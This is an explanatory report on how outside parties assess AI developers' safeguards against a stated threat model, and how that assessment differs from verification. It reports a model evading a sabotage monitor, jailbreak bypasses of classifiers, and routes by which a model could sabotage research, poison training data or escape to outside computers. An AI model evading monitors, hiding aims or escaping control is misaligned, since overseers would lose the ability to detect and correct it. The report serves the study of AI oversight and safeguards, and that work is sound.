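# Third-party assessment of AI safeguards against a defined threat model, and how it differs from verification

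## Safeguards, safety frameworks and outside assessors

In a third-party assessment of AI safeguards, someone outside an AI company judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough to prevent a stated kind of harm. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure meant to stop a model's abilities from causing harm. The threat model is a description of the harm, covering who might cause it, with what resources and by what route.

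Outside assessment matters because developers now release models that they would not offer to everyone without safeguards. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same model with strong safeguards in those two fields. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) states that these safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to all users. If the safeguards fail, the public will have access to a model close to Mythos.

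### Types of safeguard

Developers build safeguards against misuse by customers, theft of the model and misbehaviour by the model itself.

The most familiar problem is misuse, such as a customer asking a model on the developer's servers for help with a weapon. Developers train models to refuse, but people find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the training. Developers therefore usually add a classifier, a separate program that scans the conversation and blocks dangerous answers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes two checks that run in sequence. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

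Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model on their own machines and disable these safeguards. OpenAI therefore encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of the model, and restricts access to them.

A model that carries out long tasks as an agent with software tools can also do harm that nobody asked for, such as deleting files or breaking into a system outside its task. OpenAI guards against this with a monitor that scans Astra's written reasoning and actions and can pause or end a session. The monitor runs while the agent works, so damage can occur before it intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledges. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, Astra sometimes evaded the internal version of the monitor.

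The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists many other measures, including removing dangerous material from training data, verifying users' identities and sharing warnings with governments. It also describes their weaknesses. Further training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo a model's refusals, and a model may reconstruct filtered knowledge from harmless pieces. Developers respond by layering several measures, so that an attacker who defeats one meets another. This works best when the layers fail on different inputs, which is why OpenAI trains Astra's biological refusals separately from its classifiers. An assessor has to judge the layers together, because a single technique could defeat all of them even if each had good results on its own.

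### How a safety framework works

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out in advance which safeguards a model will need. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them. The frameworks most often cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

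OpenAI's handling of Astra illustrates the steps. The company tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each area, it writes a threat model and derives capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

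OpenAI then tests the model. For biological weapons, it relies on tests that stand in for the real task, such as 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. OpenAI set its warning mark at 31%, roughly the score of a virologist at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 56%, even though it refused some questions. It exceeded the warning marks on three of four such tests, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High.

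The cybersecurity tests were more realistic. OpenAI's experts told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, without hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the usual protections. Twelve hours later it had one on the official release. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so.

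A developer must add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI must have them in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the Critical requirement.

Somebody must then decide whether the residual risk, which remains after the safeguards are in place, is acceptable. For Astra, OpenAI prepared an internal report on the safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Outsiders received a summary. A determination such as the leadership's is a sufficiency claim, which goes further than saying that safeguards exist or block a measured share of attacks, because it depends on how much risk is tolerable.

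Developers mostly express that last quantity in words rather than numbers. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, called the remaining catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "low, but still not negligible". Google DeepMind tries to estimate the harm in its threat scenarios, but in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro it described these estimates as highly uncertain because historical data is lacking.

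If the risk is judged too high, the developer is supposed to stop. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

### From "too weak to be dangerous" to "safeguarded"

Until the spring of 2025, developers had little need to claim that their safeguards were sufficient, because they reported that their models fell short of the thresholds. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an August 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, documents the change, which took about three months. Anthropic said in May that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities. OpenAI said the same of ChatGPT Agent in July, as did Google DeepMind of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI of Grok 4 in August. All four companies accepted that such models could substantially help extremists, though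 not states, to create biological weapons, and all four said that their safeguards prevented this. The safeguards are "load-bearing" in that the case for releasing the models fails without them.

This was partly an admission that the older argument had become hard to make. OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it was treating the model as High anyway. By then the best models were outscoring almost all expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialities. The AI Lab Watch post had also argued that the companies' test results did not support their earlier assurances. On that view, the new argument was more candid, but it needed a different kind of evidence. The post compares what each company provided.

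| Developer | Evidence on misuse | Claim about theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An outline of its classifiers and decent evidence of their robustness | Protected against most attackers, including organised criminals, but with many insiders excluded |
| OpenAI | Much the same, in less depth | Risks "sufficiently minimized", with no attackers named |
| Google DeepMind | Almost none | Meets the second of five security levels |
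| xAI | "Filters", with no description of them | Secure against thieves other than states, with no justification |

The AI Lab Watch post called the third security level right for the models of the time, since criminals who stole the weights might publish them. It judged the level Google DeepMind claimed to be believable but too low, and xAI's claim to be very implausible. Anthropic's claimed level would have been adequate if true, but the company had added the exclusion for insiders shortly before its own standard took effect. These are one critic's readings of public documents, and a company may have better protection than it describes, which outside readers cannot check.

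The same author found some of the misuse safeguards adequate "if enabled" but doubted whether they were always on. That doubt proved justified in August 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on many conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web put the number at 133 million (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Even the most thorough testing of the classifiers would not have revealed that they were not running on these conversations.

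In 2026 developers extended the argument from safeguards to cybersecurity. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March, was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with protections for High capability in that field, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, saying that its safeguards had become robust enough. The company told ITPro that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they find, without producing a universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden requests. A narrower bypass surfaced later. Anthropic said that this bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, and trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

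Developers still argue that a model is too weak to pose a given risk, but they now make that argument about a higher capability tier. In July 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High in biology and cybersecurity, but concluded that it was not Critical because it could not carry out whole attacks on hardened targets by itself. Astra crossed that threshold eight weeks later. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an alert threshold for cyber capability but not the critical level, according to a summary of its model card by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company documents.

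Anthropic used both arguments in its September card. It assumed that Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon, and relied on safeguards to prevent this. It also argued that the model could not replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a new weapon, because it had few novel ideas and poor strategic judgement. Anthropic added that it may spend less time assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the safeguards for that threshold are in place. This is sensible if the safeguards work, but if they fail, outside readers will have less evidence about the model's capabilities.

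Arguments about misbehaviour by the model itself are also coming to depend more on safeguards. The case in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rests partly on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without detection, and partly on measures such as monitoring and sandboxing, which confines a model to a sealed-off environment. A few weeks later the company found somewhat stronger covert capabilities in Mythos 5.1 than in any earlier model. It did not think this raised the level of risk, but such a case has to rest more on safeguards as models get better at concealment.

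### Who the outside assessors are

Developers still do most of the testing. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house and used outside testers for the rest.

Some outside assessors are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading models for dangerous capabilities and tries to break their safeguards. Its American counterpart is the Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI researchers tested the safeguards of Fable 5.

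METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and reviews developers' written arguments. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in tests for scheming, in which a model pursues aims of its own while hiding them from its developers.

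The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) mainly study how auditing should work, and later sections draw on their proposals. Developers also bring in commercial firms for particular tests. Irregular specialises in the offensive cyber abilities of models. Gray Swan builds tools for automated red-teaming, the authorised attempt to defeat a safeguard to measure how well it holds.

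An assessor named in a system card has not necessarily approved the safeguards. Irregular measured how well Astra can attack computers. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which is slightly at odds with the browser attack that OpenAI's own experts reported. SecureBio measured Astra's biological knowledge with the classifiers switched off, and also examined two versions with safeguards. Gray Swan tested resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material that an agent reads. OpenAI also showed its biological threat scenarios to a few trusted third parties for comment. All of this is useful evidence, but OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

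## How assessment differs from verification

Confirming Irregular's test score for GPT-6 Astra is verification, because another tester with the same access could rerun the challenges and see whether the score holds. Assessment involves judging whether the safeguards justified the decision by OpenAI's leadership to release the model. Nobody can check that decision by rerunning the challenges, because it depends on which attackers OpenAI had in mind and how much risk it would accept.

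People who work on AI use these words inconsistently. Miranda Bogen notes in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that "red teaming", "auditing", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" are sometimes synonyms and sometimes refer to quite different activities. Bogen would like "auditing" to mean the independent verification of specific facts, but people do not always use it that way. A reader who learns that a third party has "assessed" a model's safeguards therefore knows very little without also knowing what the third party did.

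### Competing definitions

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out definitions that many organisations contributed to, including AVERI, GovAI and METR. It defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, for example a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses AI systems or the organisations that run them. Assessment covers evaluation, verification or both. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to give assurance that information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

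Under this usage, confirming that a classifier is switched on and judging whether it is good enough are both assessments. A company could therefore truthfully announce a third-party assessment of its safeguards when an outside inspector had only confirmed that the classifier was on. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar danger in financial auditing, the "expectations gap" between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what auditors have a mandate to check.

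From here on, "assessment" means, more narrowly, forming a reasoned judgement about how safe a system is, or whether its safeguards are adequate, on evidence that may include the developer's word. Verification means establishing whether one specific claim is true, on evidence stronger than the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues do not include this evidence requirement in their definition, and instead grade audits by how much the auditors take on trust. This report includes it because asking a company whether its classifier is on establishes only what the company says.

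Engineers make a related distinction between verification and validation. In *Product Validation*, part of NASA's systems engineering guidance, verification shows that a product meets every requirement in its specification, while validation shows that it does what its users need where they will use it. A product can pass verification and fail validation. To avoid this, NASA advises working out early, with the users, how the product will operate. Suppose a specification requires a classifier to block 99% of the prompts on a fixed list. A classifier that does so passes verification, but it fails validation if real attackers write prompts unlike those on the list.

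The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also uses the terms verification and validation, but distinguishes them by time. Under ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2019), a standard for bodies that check other organisations' claims, verification applies to past events or results already obtained, and the verifier confirms that the claim is truthful. Validation applies to claims about a future use or outcome, and the validator confirms only that the claim is plausible. The standard treats testing as a separate activity because a test describes a thing without confirming any claim about it. Brundage and colleagues treat evaluation in much the same way. ISO reviewed the standard in 2025 and kept it in force.

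Under both schemes, the claim that safeguards are sufficient is closer to validation than to verification, because it concerns whether the safeguards suit the real threat, including attacks that have not happened yet. But the fit is imperfect. NASA validates a product against expectations that its customers have agreed in advance, and ISO calls for every claim to be measurable against specified requirements. AI safeguards often have nothing equivalent. For example, OpenAI's commitment to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm gives a validator no requirement to measure against.

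### What outside reviewers do

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed very little risk of catastrophic sabotage, and agreed that the risk was low. In announcing the review, METR explained that it had criticised the evidence and reasoning Anthropic had set out. In a "holistic" assessment, by contrast, an outside party builds its own case for risk or safety and may start from different threat models. METR added that it had assumed Anthropic was answering in good faith on many points. Its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review, and it expected verification to become more important.

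A critic can find gaps in a developer's argument, but starts from the developer's choice of threats and mostly from the developer's facts. For example, Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much its computing effort had grown between models, and METR could not check them directly. A third party that builds its own case can choose its own threats, as METR later did in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the risks from developers' internal use of AI. It may still depend on facts that the companies supply. Verifying those facts removes the need to take the companies' word for them, but does not show that the facts are enough to establish safety.

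A negative review can show that a conclusion is poorly supported without showing that it is false. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion about automated research was inadequately supported. That finding gives readers less reason to rely on Anthropic's report, but the risk may still have been as low as Anthropic believed.

In *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research draws another distinction, between generating facts and analysing evidence. Testers generate facts when they measure a model's dangerous capabilities or try to break into a company's network. METR analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, as did AI Lab Watch when it compared the companies' claims about safeguards. Shlegeris doubts that one organisation should do both, since the skills differ. He expects that companies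 will report most of the relevant facts during the most dangerous period and that third parties will generate only a small share. An analyst would then be working several steps away from anyone who runs a test, and would gain little from sharing an office with the testers.

Shlegeris finds it "pretty weird" that papers on auditing so often conflate the two, and names *Frontier AI Auditing* as an example. The complaint has some merit, because that paper uses "evaluation" for both measuring a model and judging a company against a standard. Brundage and colleagues partly answer this. They worry about auditors who examine one component in isolation and draw conclusions about the whole organisation, a mistake that is easier to make when the testers and analysts never meet. They also allow a lead auditor to hire specialists, or several organisations to audit jointly, so different teams can work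 on the same audit.

Generating a fact is also different from verifying a claim. A red-teamer who discovers a new jailbreak has produced a fact that nobody had claimed, whereas a verifier starts from an existing claim. If Shlegeris is right that most facts will come from the companies, more claims will need verifying, because an analyst far from the tests cannot tell whether the reported results are true.

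The developers' own industry body sorts outside work by what it does for the developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions:

- **Confirmation** checks work that the developer has already done. Assessors may rerun its tests, examine whether the tests measure the right thing, or review the whole chain of reasoning from results to conclusion.
- **Robustness** work examines a safety claim by methods that the assessor chooses, including attempts to defeat the safeguards.
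- **Supplementation** gives the developer expertise or staff that it lacks, for instance to design a test in a specialised field.

Confirmation can involve either verification or assessment. An assessor who reruns a test is verifying a result, but one who reviews the reasoning has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to support the conclusion. The Forum acknowledges that it has not matched its functions to the standard terms "verification" and "validation". Its list also has no clear place for METR's holistic assessment, in which an outsider chooses the threats as well as the tests, perhaps because the document describes how developers use assessors.

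OpenAI distinguishes red-teaming from "probing", in which experts try out a model and report what they think of its abilities. In some cases it has asked outsiders to review its methods and evidence because giving them the access they needed to run tests themselves was impractical. Such a review can improve the developer's reasoning, but the developer still produces the underlying results.

### One sentence, five claims

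Suppose a developer publishes the sentence "our safeguards keep the risk of biological misuse acceptably low", which is invented but resembles what several companies have written. It is a good example of what ISO's guidelines for validation and verification programmes call a "mixed" claim, one that needs more than one sort of check. It contains or implies at least five claims.

| Claim | What the developer might mean | Evidence that would settle it | Status |
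|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A classifier screens conversations for biological misuse | Inspection of the live system | Verifiable |
| Coverage | The classifier screens every conversation, by every route to the model | A complete list of routes, with logs from each | Verifiable in principle, but the list may be incomplete |
| Measured performance | The classifier blocked 99% of the prompts in a named test | A rerun with the same prompts, scoring and version | Verifiable as a past result |
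| Adherence to procedure | The company ran the tests and obtained the approvals that its safety framework requires | Dated records and separate interviews with staff | Verifiable where the procedure is specific |
| Sufficiency | The remaining risk is acceptable | None, until someone states a threat model and a risk threshold | Open to assessment only |

The easiest claim for an inspector to settle is that the safeguard exists, provided the developer describes it precisely enough to find. xAI mentioned only "filters", which would have given an inspector little to look for. The inspector also has to examine the system that serves customers, since a demonstration copy may have different settings.

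Coverage is harder to verify because a single exception makes the claim false. Anthropic's classifiers were in place throughout the period when they failed to run on many contractor conversations, and an auditor who sampled only ordinary customer traffic would have found nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues call the need to confirm that a company has disclosed every relevant system the completeness problem. A partial remedy would be to compare independent counts of the answers the servers produced and the answers the classifier checked. If the servers produced more, some conversations must have bypassed the classifier, even if nobody had listed the route they took.

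A verifier can check a performance claim only as it was measured. Even then, the Forum warns, a rerun can differ from the original because the model's answers vary from run to run or because small changes in prompts and settings affect the result. Outsiders may also lack the exact version of the model. If the rerun gives 98.7% where the developer reported 99%, the verifier has to decide whether the difference matters. Brundage and colleagues include claims about a safeguard's effectiveness among the things an auditor can verify. That is reasonable if "effectiveness" means a score on a stated test, but a claim that the safeguard will work against future attackers is a prediction.

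Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call a safety claim fragile if independent parties cannot reproduce the check behind it, or if the claim goes beyond what the measurements support. A fragile claim may still be true. Their main concern is hidden aims. Behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, but they cannot show that it lacks a hidden aim, because a model that conceals the aim during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it.

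An auditor could verify from the records of Anthropic's bug bounty on Claude Fable 5 that nobody produced a universal jailbreak during the bounty, but no number of failed attempts could prove that no such jailbreak exists.

An auditor who verifies that a company followed its procedures may learn little about whether its actions were wise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes this point about safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Inspectors could verify that a developer is following its safety case, although with present technology this would probably require extensive access, such as reading the developer's code. The safety case would still have to be good enough that following it left little risk. Vague procedures also make compliance harder to verify. If a framework calls for "appropriate" testing, an auditor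 must judge what was appropriate before confirming that the company complied.

Safeguards can be insufficient even if all four of the other claims are true. Suppose a classifier covers every route and lets through one forbidden request in a hundred. Someone who tries once has a 1% chance of getting an answer, which rises to about 63% over a hundred attempts if the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure and developers close suspicious accounts. Even so, the same verified score could be good enough against a careless amateur and far too low against a patient attacker with many accounts. The assessor therefore has to know which attacker the developer is trying to stop and how often the developer can tolerate failure.

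### Whether the difference is only one of degree

A sceptic might say that all five claims lie on one scale, with sufficiency further along it. Verification never delivers certainty. An auditor who reads logs, for example, trusts that nobody has altered them. ISO allows for levels of assurance such as "limited" and "reasonable", and asks a verifier to establish only that a claim is "materially correct", which means judging which errors would matter to the people relying on it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, likewise places AI assessments on a range, according to how specific the question is and how independent the assessor is (CDT, 2025).

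The sceptic is right that an auditor with better access can verify several of the claims with more confidence, including those about coverage and measured performance, which both call for some judgement. But the sceptic confuses uncertainty about whether a claim is true with uncertainty about what it means. Two auditors with unlimited access to a company could agree on every fact, including that a persistent attacker would get past the safeguards about one time in twenty, and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptably low. Further inspection could not settle the matter, because they already agree on everything an inspector could find.

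A claim that risk is "acceptably low" can't be true or false until someone specifies a threat model and a threshold. ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, similarly advises that assurance needs suitable criteria, because without them any conclusion is "open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding".

Sufficiency differs from other claims that today's auditors cannot check, because better access would not supply a missing threshold. Whether a universal jailbreak exists for a given model has a definite answer, even if testers cannot search everywhere. So does whether a model has a hidden aim, and better tools may help auditors find out. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Outside verifiers mostly lack the access needed to run such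 detectors, but companies could grant it.

The sceptic's view becomes more accurate once someone supplies a threshold. A developer might claim that, of people with an undergraduate science degree who each work alone for a year, fewer than one in a thousand would get past its safeguards. That claim is either true or false, and the evidence for it can be stronger or weaker. But most of these people have not tried, so the claim is still a prediction, which in ISO's terms an assessor could find plausible but could not confirm as truthful.

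The developer could instead choose a threshold that an outside auditor can verify directly, for instance that a red team of stated skill fails to break the safeguards in 1,000 hours. Somebody would still have to judge whether surviving 1,000 hours of attack makes the risk low enough, and a developer that sets its own threshold can pick one that its safeguards already meet. But fixing the threshold lets outsiders see and dispute that judgement before they look at the test results.

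## What a threat model must specify

Before anyone can test safeguards, the developer has to turn its rules for customers into requirements for the safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives the example of a usage policy that forbids malicious cyberattacks. The matching requirement is that the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. A successful attack then counts as a failure of the safeguards, not only as a user breaking the rules. The institute also advises developers to state which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming, and offers a template of questions to guide the evaluation.

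Threat models have no standard form. For cyber risk, the AI Security Institute combines a threat actor, a "harm vector" and a target. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds the tools, skills and resources that an attack requires, the attackers' intentions and the vulnerabilities in scope. An auditor also needs to know which products the threat model covers, for how long, and whom it leaves out.

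### The attacker

If the threat model does not describe the attacker, nobody can say what a test result means. If professional red-teamers defeat a classifier in a week, the developer can answer that no real attacker is so skilled, and if students fail to defeat it, a critic can answer that real attackers are better than students.

Anthropic gave a partial description of potential attackers in May 2025, when it introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The description specifies their skill but not their funding. Anthropic was also unsure how many such people there were and how long they would need the model. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the company was still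 uncertain about attackers' skill, and gave this as one reason why test scores did not show how much a model would help with a real project lasting months.

Skill in biology is also different from skill in defeating safeguards. Anthropic considered the most likely danger to be someone using a powerful jailbreak that is already public. An auditor who tests only jailbreaks that a biology graduate could devise alone would miss this attacker, who doesn't need to be good at jailbreaking.

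The number of attackers matters because developers have to stop all of them. Even if each group has only a small chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds grows with the number of groups, just as one person's chance grows with repeated attempts.

When the threat is the model itself, the auditor needs to know its abilities and permissions instead of its budget. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report considers a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, goes through the eight routes Anthropic listed, which include hiding flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models and escaping to outside computers. Anthropic treats harmful aims that arise by accident separately from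 those somebody plants. For planted aims, the threat model must also describe the person who planted them.

### RAND's scale for thieves

A widely used scale of attackers covers theft of a model's weights, which the institute's principles do not. The research organisation RAND (2024) published the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviewing 32 experts. Its five categories of "operational capacity" combine an operation's funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access to the target. They range from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced operations by states, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Each category includes all the abilities of the ones below it.

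RAND then listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff, and scored how feasible each was for each category of attacker. Eight were probably infeasible for the three lower categories but feasible for the fourth or fifth. RAND also defined five security levels, each the protection needed to stop the category with the same number. A developer that claims the third level is therefore claiming to stop the third category of attacker, and an auditor can look up what those attackers can probably do.

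RAND acknowledges that a single scale hides some differences. The third category includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists, and the score for each method reflects whichever of them is best at it. Each score also describes a single operation, so theft is more likely if many groups try. The scale doesn't describe a customer who tries to jailbreak a model, because RAND designed it for theft.

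RAND's scale has nevertheless become a common vocabulary. Google DeepMind claims to meet the second of the scale's five security levels, and Anthropic's current policy uses the fourth as a guide for some of the most dangerous capabilities. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five categories to attackers who steal research secrets rather than weights, and lists 44 methods. It leaves organisations to decide which secrets to protect and against whom. Using the scale to describe an attacker precisely does not ensure that a developer has chosen the right attacker.

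### Access, products and versions

A person could reach a model through a public app, a vetted account, a job at the company or a stolen copy of the weights, and would face different safeguards on each route. Anthropic's February report describes several groups of users whom its biological classifiers did not restrict. One life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. Government users with security clearances could use the models without classifiers on isolated networks. An auditor who tests only the public app does not test the vetting that protects these other routes.

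The February report did not cover the platforms on which contractors converse with models and rate their answers, so an auditor could have tested every route in the report perfectly and still missed this one. The classifiers had failed to run on these conversations, and the setting that switched them off also switched off the logging. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, according to The Next Web, and were vetted by outside vendors rather than Anthropic. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

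Vague terms for access cause disputes even when everyone knows who has the model. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, a post about an early release, argues that Anthropic owed the public an analysis when it gave the model to its launch partners. Anthropic had not defined "public release", and the critic could see no principled definition that would include a later release to 40 more organisations but exclude the earlier one. An auditor checking compliance would have had to invent a definition.

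The threat model should also list model versions, or the auditor may test one model while customers use another. In February, Anthropic listed the models that had ASL-3 safeguards, including Claude Opus 4.6, and those that had weaker ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Another solution is to state in advance when an assessment extends to a new model. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), the sabotage report that METR reviewed, used evidence mainly from Claude Opus 4 and set conditions for covering later models. Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 met those conditions.

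### The route to harm and its scale

The route is the series of steps from an attacker's first question to the harm, including those the model makes easier. In February, Anthropic assumed that making a biological weapon takes months and that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or longer. It therefore worried most about jailbreaks that work across the whole subject without making the answers worse. A tester who did not know this might extract one widely available fact and announce that the safeguards had failed, although Anthropic never designed them to withhold such facts.

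Because Anthropic stated its assumption, an auditor can challenge it. The company conceded that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. It expected its safeguards to reduce that risk too, but was less confident that they would.

The auditor also needs a baseline for measuring uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of causing the harm compared with what they could do without it. Two auditors could run the same test and reach opposite conclusions because they used different baselines. In the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic compared its model's help with "other available tools". Uplift measured this way shrinks whenever a competitor releases a better model, even though attackers have become more capable. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), instead suggests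 comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

A threat model must specify the kind and size of the harm. The Frontier Model Forum suggests starting from the worst outcomes and studying precedents such as the NotPetya cyberattack. In February, Anthropic compared the harm it feared with Covid-19, citing estimates of 7–13 million excess deaths, and gave priority to weapons that could cause a pandemic. It gave chemical weapons less priority because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, and the authorities could detect the early ones.

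If a threat model doesn't specify which harms the safeguards cover, an auditor may test for the wrong ones. When Anthropic launched its ASL-3 classifiers, they covered only biological weapons, while the capability threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. An auditor who worked from the threshold would have reported failures on subjects the classifiers did not yet cover.

### The period

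An assessment can become out of date within weeks because developers keep changing their models and safeguards. Anthropic's policy is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The August report covered models up to 15 July, so it did not include Claude Opus 5, which was released later. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions on which their findings depend and withdraw the findings when those conditions no longer hold. Otherwise a company could keep citing an audit of safeguards it has since replaced.

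### Exclusions

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard was unusually clear about which thieves the company did not expect to stop.

| Covered | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
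| Employees without access to systems that handle the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |

Anthropic left out the strongest states because it expected tests to confirm that the model would add little to what they could already do. It left out well-placed employees because it thought the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than theft of the model's weights. It also thought few employees could steal the weights.

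The argument about employees is weak, because one thief who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. An auditor who held Anthropic only to its own standard could not fault the exclusion, but anyone can dispute it because Anthropic published it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post from AI Lab Watch, asks OpenAI for a similar account of which attackers it does and does not plan to withstand.

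In February 2026, Anthropic stopped setting fixed lists of controls for future models, though it still uses the term "ASL-3" for safeguards already in place. For each dangerous capability, its policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make and the threats that argument should cover.

| Capability | Threats to cover |
|---|---|
| Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams; opportunistic theft of weights |
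| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | Well-funded and well-staffed groups, probably with security near RAND's fourth level |
| Sabotage by a model with extensive access to sensitive systems | The model itself |
| Automating the work of top research teams | All users, including those with the backing of leading states; insiders up to the chief executive; the model itself |

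These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. For known weapons, it plans to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. For new weapons, it plans to apply protection of at least that strength to more uses. The recommendations involve much stronger attackers than the plan does, so an auditor has to decide which of the two to judge the company against.

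### A vague phrase rewritten

The phrase "prevent misuse by bad actors" leaves every field blank. The version below is invented, including its numbers, and omits technical detail.

- **Requirement:** The safeguards must prevent the attackers described here from getting sustained help with a biological weapon.
- **Attackers:** Up to 50 separate groups of one to three people, each with undergraduate science degrees, $50,000 and a year to spend. They can use any jailbreak available online.
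- **Access:** Ordinary paid accounts, which they may open under false names, and contractor accounts.
- **Route:** The group returns to the model for months. The model helps most with planning and correcting mistakes.
- **Harm:** An attack with a known disease that kills at least 1,000 people.
- **Products:** Versions 4 and 4.1 of the model, wherever the developer or its partners offer them.
- **Period:** Six months from release, or until the developer changes the model or its classifiers.
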